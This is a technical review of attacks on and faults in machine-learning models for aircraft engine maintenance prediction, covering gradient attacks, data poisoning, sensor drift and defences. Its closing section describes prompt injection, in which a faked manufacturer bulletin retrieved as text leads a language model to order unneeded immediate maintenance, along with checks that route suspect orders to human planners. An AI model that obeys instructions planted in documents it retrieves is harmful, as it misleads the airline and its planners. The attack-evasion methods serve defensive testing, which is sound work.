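In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU with a perturbation budget of 0.3. They used 37 FD001 test engines and ran the basic iterative method (BIM) for 100 steps of 0.003. These steps add up to exactly 0.3, so clipping to the budget never had any effect.

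They write that FGSM increased the CNN's error by 231%. However, a later paper from the same laboratory, *RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023), gives the error as 7.92 before the attack and 18.35 after it, which is 2.3 times the original and an increase of 132%. Kundu and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point within the budget. Their strongest version restarts from many random points and keeps the result with the largest error.

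| Attack | Study | Change allowed | CNN error, clean → attacked | GRU error, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous random injection | Mode and colleagues | 3 sensors, up to 0.05% | 7.50 → 139.15 cycles | 5.36 → 43.80 cycles |
| FGSM | Mode and Hoque | 14 sensors, budget 0.3 | 7.92 → 18.35 cycles | 5.77 → 11.22 cycles |
| BIM | Mode and Hoque | 14 sensors, budget 0.3 | 7.92 → 31.23 cycles | 5.77 → 25.79 cycles |
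| Projected gradient descent with restarts | Kundu and colleagues | 14 sensors, budget 0.3 | 7.92 → 45.38 cycles | 5.77 → 40.56 cycles |
| Universal pattern | Basak and colleagues | 14 sensors, budget 0.01 | Not tested | 13.63% → 43.88% |

The injection result is hard to reconcile with the gradient results. A budget of 0.3 on all 14 sensors should include every change that the injection attack made, as long as 0.05% of a reading is less than 30% of the sensor's range. A thorough search of the larger budget should therefore cause at least as much error. Yet the CNN's error is 139 cycles after tiny random changes and only 45 after much larger, optimised ones. The networks were trained separately, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Either the gradient attacks missed far worse inputs, or the injected changes were larger than 0.05% of a reading. Mode and colleagues published their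 code, so a tester could check this before relying on either result.

Mode and Hoque kept only engines with at least 150 cycles of data because longer records make prediction easier. Without an attack, their GRU's error was 7.62 on the full test set and 5.77 on the 37 engines. Under FGSM, its error was 11.22, still lower than the 13.28 that Ürgen and Altınel report for a harder set of engines with no attack.

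A higher average error may not change any maintenance decision. In one example, BIM raised the CNN's prediction of an engine's remaining life from 125 to 250 cycles, and in another it lowered the prediction from 132 to 78. If engines are removed at a predicted 30 cycles, neither change would affect the decision. A more useful result would be the number of engines within 30 cycles of failure whose predictions the attack raised above that threshold.

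Basak and colleagues use percentage error, which gives more weight to engines close to failure. Their universal pattern raised the share of predictions that were more than 10% too high from 20.87% to 81.50% for the GRU, and from 28.41% to 86.86% for an LSTM. But by this measure, predicting 23 flights for an engine with 20 left counts as a success for the attacker, though an airline might hardly notice the difference.

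The attacks also work on models the attacker has never seen. When Mode and Hoque used the CNN to compute changes to the readings and gave the altered readings to the GRU, the GRU's error was 12.23 under FGSM and 24.12 under BIM. Direct attacks on the GRU gave errors of 11.22 and 25.79, so knowing the target model made little difference. Basak and colleagues found similar results when they transferred attacks between their two networks.

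Three of these studies come from one laboratory at the University of Missouri, and Basak and colleagues used that laboratory's trained models, so the findings are not fully independent. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) provide independent support in *DODEM*, for which they trained their own networks in San Diego. They used a CNN trained on FD001 to compute input changes, then tested these on models for FD002, another C-MAPSS subset. The models' average RMSE was 79.9, compared with 46.7 when the changes were computed on a CNN trained on FD002 itself. An attacker may therefore not need the target's own training data, although both subsets come from the same simulator. Someone attacking an airline would still need records from a similar engine.

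These attacks all date from 2019 to 2023 but are still in use. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses the universal pattern as its sensor attack. Outside the simulated engines, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* reports successful attacks on two real-world prognostics applications.

### Are the altered readings realistic?

Basak and colleagues scaled each sensor's readings to between 0 and 1 and used Mode and Hoque's trained models, so a budget of 0.3 presumably means 30% of that sensor's range in the data. For a hypothetical temperature sensor that ranges from 1,380 to 1,440 degrees, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of up to 18 degrees in either direction, and a budget of 0.01 allows up to 0.6 degrees.

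Mode and Hoque call the larger budget stealthy because the altered readings often stay within the sensor's normal limits. But FD001 engines all run at one operating condition, so most of a sensor's range comes from wear and noise, and a change of 30% can remove much of the evidence of wear. If the model then predicts a longer life, it may be responding correctly to readings that match a healthier engine, and a human expert given the same readings might make the same mistake. The universal attack is more worrying in this respect because its changes are much smaller.

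Readings that each stay within their limit can also be inconsistent with each other. FGSM sets the direction of change separately for each sensor and flight, so it can push linked fan-speed channels in opposite directions or make a temperature jump up and down between flights. None of the four attack studies requires linked channels to agree, so a consistency check might catch many of these attacks. A fairer test would let the attacker change the independent measurements and then recalculate the rest from them.

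The LSTM and GRU each take 80 cycles of readings from 14 sensors, or 1,120 numbers. Many tiny changes to these numbers add up, which helps explain how a budget of 0.01 can have a large effect. But the long input also makes the attack harder for someone who alters only new readings on an aircraft, because they can change one cycle of readings per flight and need 80 flights to change the whole input.

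The universal pattern is even harder to apply on the aircraft, because it generally contains a different change for each of the 80 positions in the input. Today's reading is in position 80 for today's prediction and position 79 for the next one, so the attacker would have to alter the same reading differently each time. Only someone who can change the assembled input just before the model runs could do this. The injection attack is more realistic on the aircraft because it changes each reading once.

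### Who could write to the data?

Mode and colleagues describe an engine-monitoring system that stores readings on the aircraft and sends them to the ground in batches, where the maintenance model analyses them. An attacker could alter the data at any of these stages.

In their scenario, the attacker attaches a device to the aircraft's CAN bus, a type of network that connects electronic units. They cite a US government alert that someone with physical access to certain aircraft could use such a device to inject false readings. The alert supports the general idea, but the experiments used data files and did not show that anyone could reach an airliner's engine data this way. The 2019 and 2023 papers also mention an article suggesting that a cyberattack might have caused the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. They offer no evidence for that theory, and it does not strengthen their case.

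An attacker could replace a whole batch of data during transmission, but only if the receiving system fails to verify who sent it and whether it has changed. On the ground, the attacker might be an employee, a contractor or an intruder with a stolen login. Ground access fits the published gradient attacks best because it lets the attacker rewrite old readings as well as new ones, and may also let them query the model.

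Mode and colleagues argue that an attacker with this much access to an aircraft might falsify sensor readings rather than attack something more important, such as the navigation system. Defences are more likely to detect a direct attack, they say, whereas false readings within a sensor's accepted range can remain hidden until maintenance is overdue.

The reply explains why an attacker might prefer the subtle attack, but it leaves out how uncertain the result would be. The attack works only if the engine is already about to fail, the attacker keeps altering its readings, and scheduled inspections miss the damage. Causing false alarms is easier, because the airline loses money as soon as it removes a healthy engine. The seller of a used engine might also want to make it look healthier. A ground-based attacker with a financial motive therefore seems more plausible than a saboteur with a device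 on the aircraft.

### Inspection photographs

Gradient attacks began in image recognition, and the original FGSM work fooled GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Images suit these attacks because they have many pixels. The more inputs a model has, the wider the gap between the worst shift in its output and a typical random one. In a linear model with equal weights, the worst shift is about 4 times the typical one for 14 sensors, but 1,000 times for an image with a million pixels. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can therefore have a large effect on the model's output.

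An attacker could use the same methods to make inspection software miss a crack or dent. This is an inference from other fields, since the aviation studies above cover only attacks on sensor readings. The attacker would need to change the image file after the camera takes the photograph and before the software analyses it. A mark on the aircraft itself would have to work from several angles and in different light, and a mechanic might clean it off.

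A tester should also try cruder attacks that require no gradient, such as replacing a photograph of a damaged panel with one of an undamaged panel. An inspector who looks closely can still see the damage after a gradient attack, but a replaced photograph deceives the inspector as well as the software unless the system can prove which aircraft and panel the image shows.

### Poisoning through maintenance records

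Failures are rare, so an attacker who poisons the training data may need to alter very few records. Suppose an airline has records of 1,000 removals, 20 of which followed a failure. Someone who relabels five of those failures as routine removals changes only 0.5% of the records but hides a quarter of the failures.

False failure dates can similarly mislead a model that predicts remaining life. Suppose the records for 10% of engines show failure 20 flights later than it happened. If those engines otherwise resemble the rest, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict about two flights too many near the end of every engine's life. Ordinary validation will not reveal the problem if the test records contain the same false dates.

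Altered sensor readings can also become training data. Mode and Hoque describe a system that periodically retrains its model on new readings. If an attacker has changed those readings to hide wear, the retrained model may learn to treat worn engines as healthy, and it could keep making that error after the attack ends.

The evidence for poisoning comes from other fields. The four C-MAPSS attack studies change only the inputs to trained models, and Arunkumar and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot alter the prediction model or the data used to calibrate their defence. The published results therefore do not show how many false records it would take to mislead an airline's model. A tester could measure this on a copy of the training data by relabelling one failure, then two, and so on, retraining the model each time. Workshop reports, parts orders and flight logs often describe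 the same event, so the test should also check whether comparing them would expose the change. The comparison should also catch honest clerical errors, which can look exactly like poisoning.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training gives the model altered examples together with the correct answers. In its standard form, it chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average value of

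max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the budget.

Here y is the correct answer. The model therefore learns from the worst changes that the attack algorithm can find.

Kundu and colleagues found that adversarial training made models only slightly less accurate on clean data. Standard adversarial training raised the GRU's error on clean data from 5.77 to 5.97 cycles and the CNN's from 7.92 to 8.20. With a variant they propose, which approximates the model's weights, the errors were 5.90 and 8.08. Across the four models they tested, error on clean data rose by 2% to 4%.

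Under the strongest attack tested, at a budget of 0.3, the CNN's reported error was about 37 cycles above its original error on clean data without standard adversarial training, and 0.76 cycles above it with that training.

One of Kundu and colleagues' results suggests that the attacks on the defended models were too weak. At a budget of 1.3, the GRU with the new defence had an error of 5.65 under FGSM, lower than its 5.90 with no attack. A budget of 1.3 is more than a sensor's whole range, so the attacker could replace a failing engine's readings with those of a new one. Any model that predicts accurately from genuine readings would then be wrong about the failing engine. Harmful changes must therefore exist at this budget, and the attack missed them, so the low error does not mean that the model is safe. Kundu and colleagues also note that an attacker may not know about their weight approximation,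 but a defence should not depend on that.

Gungor and colleagues found a clearer trade-off with a different version of adversarial training. It reduced the error on altered data by 40% on average, and by 67% at best, but made the models significantly less accurate on clean data. Outside aviation, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2024) reports defences that reduced the error by 72.41% on electricity data and 94.81% on hard-disk data. The large differences between these results suggest that an airline should measure on its own model how much a defence helps with altered data and how much it reduces accuracy on clean data.

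### Can outlier detection catch the attack?

Outlier detection looks for readings that differ from normal data, without changing the prediction model. Gungor and colleagues calculated 37 features of the sensor records, such as averages and measures of irregularity, and compared two detection algorithms. The better one, which looks for records with few close neighbours among the normal ones, achieved an average F₂ score of 89%, against 63% for the other.

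The F₂ score combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) with recall R (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

The detection score gives more weight to recall than to precision, so a good score can hide many false alarms. On one data set where 1% of the inputs were altered, the better detector scored 78%. A detector that caught every attack could get that score even if 59% of its alarms were false. Attacks on a real airline would presumably be much rarer than 1%, so a larger share of alarms would be false. The scores are also somewhat inflated because Gungor and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result.

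Their full system combines both defences. If the detector raises an alarm, an adversarially trained model makes the prediction, and otherwise the ordinary model does. This avoided most of the loss of accuracy on clean data and reduced the error by up to 64.6% compared with the ordinary model alone. But an attacker who gets past the detector faces the ordinary, undefended model. The attacks in their tests targeted the prediction models and did not try to avoid the detector.

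Arunkumar and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the defence. One of their targets was a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far readings are from the average while allowing for how sensors normally move together. Suppose two sensors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by 1, the squared distance is about 1.05. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, it is 20. The detector should therefore catch changes that break the sensors' usual relationship, but it may miss an attacker who moves them together.

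The adaptive attacker defeated this detector on 50.4% of the inputs and adversarial training on 48.5%. Arunkumar and colleagues had an interest in showing the weaknesses of these older methods, because they were comparing them with their own defence. Theirs is a monitor that checks whether predicted life changes at a physically possible rate. Still, both older defences look much weaker here than in the tests where the attacker did not take them into account.

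A tester should therefore search for failures with the defence switched on. For an outlier detector that raises an alarm when its score D exceeds a threshold τ, the search becomes

maximise f(x + δ), with every change in δ no larger than ε and D(x + δ) ≤ τ.

The result is the largest overprediction the search could find without setting off the detector. The tester can then compare the attacked prediction with the airline's removal threshold to work out how many flights late the alarm would be. The detector's threshold τ should be one the airline could use in practice, because a detector that raises constant false alarms will look strong in this test, but the airline will probably soon switch it off.

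## Which data faults mislead a model without any attacker?

Worn sensors, poor photographs and careless records can mislead a maintenance model without an attacker. So can accurate data from an aircraft unlike those the model was trained on. Slow sensor drift is probably the hardest of these faults to catch, because it looks like wear in the part being monitored. Its effect on predicted engine life is also poorly measured, since the most detailed recent experiment on simulated engines tested missing readings, clock errors and noise, but not drift.

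### Sensor faults and how to reproduce them

To reproduce a sensor fault, a tester takes a clean record, alters it the way the fault would, and runs the model on both versions. The engine has not changed, so the correct answer stays the same, and any difference between the two predictions comes from the fault.

| Fault | How to reproduce it | What sets the severity | Error it tends to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
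| Bias | Add a fixed amount to one sensor from a chosen flight onwards | Size of the offset | Missed failure if the engine now looks healthier, false alarm if it looks more worn |
| Slow drift | Add an amount that grows with every flight | Growth per flight and number of flights | The same, but harder to notice |
| Stuck value | Repeat the last good reading | Number of flights | Missed failure, because the sensor stops showing new wear |
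| Dropout | Delete readings | Share deleted and length of the gaps | Missed failure if the software fills gaps with old readings |
| Swapped channels | Exchange two columns | How much the two sensors differ | Between left and right engines, a missed failure on one and a false alarm on the other |
| Unit error | Convert one channel, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit | Size of the conversion | An absurd prediction, which a range check should prevent |
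| Misaligned clock | Shift one channel by a few seconds | Length of the shift | Either error, mostly while the engine is changing power |

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, built a test of this kind for forecasting models in four fields outside aviation, including wind turbines. Each fault ranges from harmless to a fixed limit. Drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations of the sensor's readings, noise reaches 1, and missing data can remove half of the input. The researchers chose these limits to make the data sets comparable and did not estimate them from real faults, so an airline would need its own, perhaps from calibration records. In engine data, much of a sensor's variation can come from wear, so an offset of 0.75 standard deviations might cancel much of the wear signal.

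Some sensor faults cause errors proportional to the reading. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses recordings from a car-engine test bench in which sensor faults scale the readings from about 120 seconds in until the end. A 2% error of this type adds 12 degrees to a reading of 600 and 18 degrees to a reading of 900, so the error is largest at high power.

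The effect of a clock error depends on which part of the flight the model uses. If exhaust temperature climbs by 20 degrees a second during take-off, a two-second shift creates an error of 40 degrees, but in steady cruise it creates almost none. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) averages each sensor's readings over the cruise, so a small shift would hardly matter. It would matter more in *Pneuma* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 71,451 airline flights, which keeps only the moments when each flight changes phase, such as from taxi to take-off.

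### How slow drift hides wear or imitates it

Suppose a model predicts an engine's remaining flights from exhaust temperature alone. Wear raises the temperature by 0.2 degrees per flight, and the model subtracts five flights for each extra degree, so with a good sensor the prediction falls by one per flight. The airline removes the engine when the prediction reaches 30, and the sensor starts to drift when the engine has 70 flights left.

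- If the sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 degrees per flight, the prediction falls by 1.5 per flight. The alarm sounds after 27 flights, with 43 left, which is 13 flights too early.
- If it drifts downwards by 0.05 degrees per flight, the prediction falls by 0.75 per flight. The alarm sounds after 54 flights, with only 16 left.
- If it drifts downwards by 0.1 degrees per flight, the prediction falls by 0.5 per flight. The engine fails while the model still predicts 35 flights, and the alarm never sounds.

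The drift in the last case totals only 7 degrees. A real model uses several sensors, so one drifting sensor would usually move the prediction less than in this example.

Routine data processing does little to remove drift. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* corrects each reading for flight conditions, compares it with the same engine's early life, and then smooths the result:

new average = 0.25 × latest reading + 0.75 × previous average

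Airlines' own monitoring typically smooths readings in the same way, giving the latest one a weight of 0.1 to 0.3. With a weight of 0.25, a single false spike of 8 degrees moves the average by at most 2 degrees, and the effect then fades. The average still reflects almost all of a steady drift, with a lag of (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3 flights.

Comparing a sensor with the others is a better check. A failing component usually affects several readings. In the light-aircraft simulator in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), for example, an engine fault changes the power, which then changes engine speed, airspeed and altitude. A drifting sensor changes only its own reading, and an experiment on simulated turbofans in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) uses this difference to detect sensor faults. The software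 predicts each of 14 sensors from the other 13 and four operating variables, and a large mismatch raises an alarm. When a faulty row raised an alarm, the software identified the right sensor in 89.4% of cases. That figure excludes faults that raised no alarm, which presumably include many drifts in their early stages.

Even perfect software could not always tell drift from wear. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*, Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026) try to recover ten health indicators (the efficiency and mass flow of five engine components) from seven sensors. For small changes at one flight condition, the problem is approximately

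y = Hx + b

where y holds the changes in the seven readings, x the changes in the ten indicators, and b any sensor drift. H is a table with seven rows and ten columns. Because it has more columns than rows, at least three independent combinations of wear leave all seven readings unchanged. If the rows are independent, there is also some x for which Hx equals any given b, so every possible drift matches some combination of component changes.

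Many of those combinations are implausible, such as a turbine that becomes more efficient without a repair, and software can reject them. Using earlier readings also helps. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues found an average percentage error of 14% for a network that used a history of readings and 17% for one that used readings from a single moment. Their simulated sensors had noise but no drift.

### Measured effects on simulated engines

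*Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (Zhuang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) injected four faults into C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS, a newer simulation based on recorded flight conditions. The faults were randomly missing readings, gaps across all sensors, clock errors, and noise that grows as the engine wears.

Randomly missing readings did surprisingly little harm to their own model. On FD001, its error was 16.68 cycles with half of the readings missing and 19.43 with 90% missing. Wear is slow, so a tenth of the readings can still show the trend. The error of an LSTM network given interpolated values in place of the missing ones rose much more, from 24.13 to 38.50. With complete data, *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Attention-LSTM Neural Network of Aircraft Engines* (Dida, Cheriet and Belhadj, 2025) reports an error of 12.33 on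 FD001.

Zhuang and colleagues varied each fault separately on N-CMAPSS. The table shows the error, in cycles, for their model and two earlier ones at the strongest setting of each fault.

| Fault | Zhuang and colleagues' model | ACSSM | Sparse MFMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base setting | 7.37 | 8.38 | 20.65 |
| More frequent gaps | 19.07 | 29.52 | 38.93 |
| Longer gaps | 8.39 | 12.12 | 23.25 |
| Larger clock errors | 9.90 | 19.84 | 21.97 |
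| Stronger noise | 12.25 | 14.17 | 21.95 |

The frequency of gaps mattered far more than their length. Two models can also perform almost equally well until a fault occurs. In the table, ACSSM was only one cycle worse in the base setting but ten cycles worse with bad clocks. Windmann and colleagues found something similar on wind-turbine data, where two networks slightly beat a GRU on clean inputs but had larger errors than it did under faults.

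Zhuang and colleagues designed both the faults and the model that did best under them, and some results varied a lot between runs. None of their faults pushes a reading steadily in one direction, so the results don't cover bias or drift. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025), a review of methods for adapting engine models to new conditions, also calls sensor malfunction under-explored.

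These error figures don't distinguish late warnings from early ones. Dida and colleagues also use NASA's scoring rule, which penalizes late warnings more heavily. The penalty is e^(d/10) − 1 for overestimating remaining life by d cycles and e^(d/13) − 1 for underestimating it by d cycles. An estimate 20 cycles too high is penalized 6.4, and one 20 cycles too low is penalized 3.7. This difference matters a great deal for drift, which can cause either error depending on its direction.

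### Photographs

According to *Techno-Economic analysis for Smart Hangar inspection operations* (2025), people inspecting an aircraft by eye usually find dents wider than 10 mm and aim to find cracks at least 12.7 mm long. A tester can judge image blur against those sizes. If a drone drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s and the shutter stays open for 0.01 seconds, the image smears by 5 mm. A crack 0.5 mm wide that runs across the direction of movement loses about 90% of its contrast, and the software will probably miss it. A shutter ten times faster reduces the smear to 0.5 mm.

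Glare also tends to cause missed damage. A tester can brighten part of a photograph until it turns white and measure severity as the share of the damaged area that disappears. The edge of a reflection can look like a scratch and cause a false alarm. Dirt on the lens covers the same part of every picture, so the test should keep the smear in one place while the position of the damage varies. Dirt on the aircraft can hide a crack or look like one.

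The tester can imitate a new camera by reducing the resolution of the pictures or changing their colours. An unfamiliar surface finish, such as a new livery or a patch of bare primer, is harder to imitate, so real photographs of damage on that finish are better. The tester then grades severity by how much the new finish differs from those in the training pictures. The software may miss dents on a dark finish that it would find on white paint, and a strongly textured finish may cause false alarms.

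Few published studies measure these effects on aircraft in service. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that detectors become less reliable when the production line, lighting, blade position or surface background changes, but it covers only blades in a factory. Its remedy is a detector that keeps adjusting itself during use, partly by treating its own detections as correct. This improved results but complicates testing, because the model keeps changing after it passes a test.

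### Maintenance records

A wrong part or serial number attaches one component's history to another. The tester can reproduce this fault by swapping the numbers of two similar components, with severity measured as the share of records swapped. If one of the two is failing, the model will probably miss that failure and raise a false alarm on the other.

Late maintenance entries put failure labels on the wrong flights. Lin and colleagues label the 100 flights before each recorded fault as warning flights. If mechanics replace a valve promptly but record the fault 30 flights late, 30 healthy flights after the repair count as warnings, and the 30 earliest true warning flights drop out. A model trained on such labels will tend to raise false alarms soon after repairs. The tester measures the effect by moving the recorded dates by 10 flights, then 20, and retraining the model each time.

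Airlines also remove many components that the workshop later finds to be sound. If the airline counts each removal as a failure, the model learns to predict removals rather than failures. If 30 of 100 removed valves were sound, a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would raise 30 false alarms for every 70 correct ones. Comparing a model trained on all removals with one trained only on failures the workshop confirmed would show how much the mislabeled removals affect predictions.

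Software that searches free text for failures can miss those recorded under a different abbreviation. Lin and colleagues' labels include PRV, for a pressure-regulating valve on the Airbus A320, and PRSOV, for a pressure-regulating and shutoff valve on the Boeing 777. A search for "PRV" misses the 777 valve. The model would then treat flights before a 777 valve fault as healthy and miss failures. A tester can substitute another station's abbreviations in a growing share of entries and count how many failures the search misses.

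### A new engine variant, a new route, a repair

Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from. Every sensor may be working perfectly.

A new engine variant has no history at the airline. El Mir and colleagues explain that predictive systems start with data from the manufacturer's design and test programmes, which airline data gradually supplement or replace. If healthy engines of the new variant run hotter than the old ones, the model may raise false alarms, and if they run cooler, it may miss failures. Comparing each engine with its own early readings removes a constant difference, but it does not help if the new variant wears differently. A tester can leave one variant out of the training data, test the model on it, then add its flights back a few at a time to see how many the model needs.

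When an airline changes its routes, the same engines fly in different conditions. Ürgen and Altınel sort the flights in FD004 into six groups by altitude, speed and throttle, and compare each reading with the training average for its group. Their error was 15.71 cycles, not much above the 13.28 for FD001, but the test flights came from the same six groups. If an airline starts flying to a hot, high airport, the software will put those flights in the nearest existing group. Suppose a healthy engine's turbine outlet temperature is then 10 degrees above the group's average, and the standard deviation is 5 degrees. The reading is two standard deviations too high, and because this temperature rises with wear, the model may raise a false alarm. A move to cooler routes could hide a real fault. The tester can retrain the model without one group and then test it on that group. The severity is how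 far that group lies from the others.

A repair resets part of a component's condition, and neither C-MAPSS nor N-CMAPSS includes repairs. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues added repairs to their simulation, each restoring 60% to 80% of the lost health, so a compressor that has lost 5 points of efficiency regains 3 to 4. The Kalman filter, a standard method that updates its estimate of engine health with each new reading, was the most accurate on several indicators but performed poorly after maintenance. The model by Zhuang and colleagues is built to favour declining health, to stop it from predicting that an engine recovers without repair. This is sensible between repairs but could slow the model's response to a real improvement and cause a false alarm.

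A repair can also mislead a model that uses a long history. Ürgen and Altınel's FD001 model takes 50 flights as input, so its input would mix readings from before and after a repair for 49 flights. Washing a compressor can improve its temperatures without repairing a damaged blade, and the model may then miss the failure. A tester can simulate maintenance by joining a worn engine's record to a healthier engine's and varying the difference in health between them.

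### What real airline data show

El Mir and colleagues report that airlines, manufacturers and repair firms are often unwilling to share data. Lin and colleagues, some of whom work at China Southern Airlines, describe their benchmark as the first large public one of its kind from mainline airliners. It covers the systems that supply compressed air for uses such as cabin pressure on four aircraft types, from December 2021 to June 2026. The Boeing 787 gets this air from electrically driven compressors, and the other three types get it from their engines. The benchmark's labels come from maintenance logs.

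Lin and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold so that it caught at least 10% of the warning flights, then measured what share of its alarms were correct. The best classifier averaged 60% across nine combinations of aircraft and fault, while the best anomaly detector, which learned only from normal flights, averaged 23%. Early symptoms overlap with ordinary variation between flights, so they are hard to find without labelled examples.

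One of the faults is in a sensing line, which is part of the measuring system. On the A320, three classifiers scored 100% on this fault, while the best anomaly detector scored 18%. One of the three, MambaSL, scored only 11% on the same fault on the closely related A321, even though Lin and colleagues trained it separately for each aircraft type. They did not train a model on one type and test it on the other, which would have measured distribution shift directly.

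The benchmark also provides little evidence about accidental data faults. Lin and colleagues removed flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor data, and they excluded the 50 flights after each fault from the normal examples. This made sense for comparing models, but an airline's software has to handle flights like the ones they removed. Because the data are public, a tester could add missing values and sensor errors to the real flight records and measure the effect on a model.

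### Ordinary faults or worst-case search?

Some researchers would test ordinary faults first because they happen so often. Windmann and colleagues write that sensor failures "are not rare edge cases", and *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes false or uninformative alarms from sensor and cable faults as a challenge in industrial monitoring. The published attacks on engine models, by contrast, are all experiments. Ordinary faults are therefore plausibly common in aircraft too, but none of these studies gives a rate, and Windmann and colleagues say their benchmark does not estimate one. An airline could get a first estimate by counting the flights its data filters reject and the sensors it replaces.

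The case for worst-case search is that a catalogue contains only the faults somebody thought of, at the settings somebody chose. In the earlier hypothetical engine, random noise caused a missed failure only once in 2,048 trials, while a deliberate search immediately found the combination that caused it. The counterargument is that such a rare combination may never occur in service.

The best evidence that the two methods find different weaknesses is indirect, because it comes from training. Windmann and colleagues compared adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes, with training on simulated faults. On the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise did the most harm, adversarial training was one of the two methods that most reduced the relative loss of accuracy. On road-traffic data, where stuck and missing readings did the most harm, it increased the relative loss, and training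 on simulated faults worked best. A search over small changes to the values may therefore reveal little about how a model handles missing data. But on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, training on simulated faults helped in some training runs and not in others.

A tester can also search within the catalogue. With 14 sensors, 3 types of fault, 50 starting flights and 10 levels of severity, there are 21,000 single faults, and a computer can try them all. A search algorithm becomes useful for pairs of faults, of which there are about 220 million. Windmann and colleagues tested only one fault at a time, so the effect of combinations is largely unknown. An airline short of time should probably run all the single faults first, with limits taken from its own records, and then search for the pairs that delay a removal alarm the most.

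## What changes when a language model turns predictions into work orders?

A language model that writes work orders reads documents as well as predictions, so an attacker can mislead it through either. It can also request the wrong work even when the prediction is correct. The most detailed experiment on this problem is ConfGuard, in which Arunkumar and colleagues put two automatic checks around a language model. On simulated engines, the checks stopped most sudden manipulation, but slow manipulation and wrong part numbers got through.

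### From sensor readings to a work order

In ConfGuard, a maintenance model estimates an engine's remaining useful life (RUL) from sensor readings taken over its last 30 flights. A search program then retrieves a passage from the maintenance manuals. The language model reads the estimate and the passage and decides how urgent the work is. It also chooses the procedure, the part numbers and a technician with the right certificate, and issues the work order.

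Other designs give the language model a smaller or larger role. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, a classifier lists the most likely faults, and a language model combines the list with stored knowledge about each fault to write a diagnosis and maintenance recommendations. In *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Dimidov and Frank, 2026), the language model itself estimates an engine's remaining life from a picture that compares the engine with similar past ones.

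In ConfGuard, a misleading document cannot change the estimate, because a separate model calculates it from the sensor readings alone. If one language model both calculated the estimate and made the decision, a misleading document might change the estimate as well as the decision. A buyer may not know which design a product uses, as with the agent on Boeing's Dataliner platform.

### A correct estimate and a wrong decision

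Language models receive both instructions and reference material as text, so they sometimes obey an instruction that appears inside a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In an example from Arunkumar and colleagues, the maintenance model estimates from unaltered readings that an engine has 70 cycles left, with an interval of 42.1 to 97.9. A retrieved passage, faked to look like a manufacturer's bulletin, calls for immediate replacement. The language model reports the 70 cycles correctly but requests immediate maintenance, although the estimate justifies only an inspection. Checking the reported number against the interval would miss this error because 70 lies inside it.

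An accidental error could have the same result. The search program might retrieve a genuine bulletin for a different engine variant, and the language model might apply it to this one.

### ConfGuard's two checks

The history check runs before the language model. An engine's remaining life should fall by one cycle per flight and should not rise, apart from healthy engines, whose estimates can stay at the 125-cycle cap. ConfGuard carries earlier accepted estimates forward to today and takes the middle value:

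expected life = median of (earlier estimate − flights since then)

Suppose the last three accepted estimates were 72, 70 and 71 cycles, made three, two and one flights ago. Subtracting the flights since then gives 69, 68 and 70, so the expected remaining life is 69 cycles. ConfGuard uses up to 30 earlier estimates, and its tolerance is about 20 cycles. A new estimate of 45 or 95 would therefore go to a human planner. A simpler check that accepted any value normal for the fleet would pass both.

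The urgency check runs after the language model and compares its decision with a fixed rule:

- immediate maintenance if the whole interval is below 25 cycles
- no action if the whole interval is above 60 cycles
- an inspection in all other cases

The interval of 42.1 to 97.9 warrants an inspection, so ConfGuard rejects the request for immediate maintenance. The language model gets one chance to correct its answer before the case goes to a planner.

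The published rule can't be exactly the one that produced the results. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 27.9 cycles, so it would be entirely below 25 only if the estimate were below −2.9, yet the experiments include many orders for immediate maintenance. One of the paper's calculations treats maintenance as due once the lower end of the interval drops below 25, which is more cautious and fits the results better. The 70-cycle example leads to an inspection under both versions, but anyone repeating the experiment should check which version the code uses.

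### Results on simulated engines

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the history check on all 10,196 windows from the 100 FD001 test engines. The attacker knew the thresholds and could shift one estimate by up to 65 cycles. With a fixed range instead of the history check, the attacker could cause a false alarm in 52.9% of windows from healthy engines (more than 60 cycles left) and hide the problem in 15.1% of windows from failing ones (fewer than 25 left). The history check cut these figures to 4.6% and zero. It sent 2.7% of unaltered windows to a planner, within the 5% target. The outlier detector and adversarial training described earlier failed against such attackers about half the time.

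The check was less complete on FD004, where flight conditions vary. Hidden failures fell from 80.8% to 9.9%, and false alarms from 22.1% to 3.8%.

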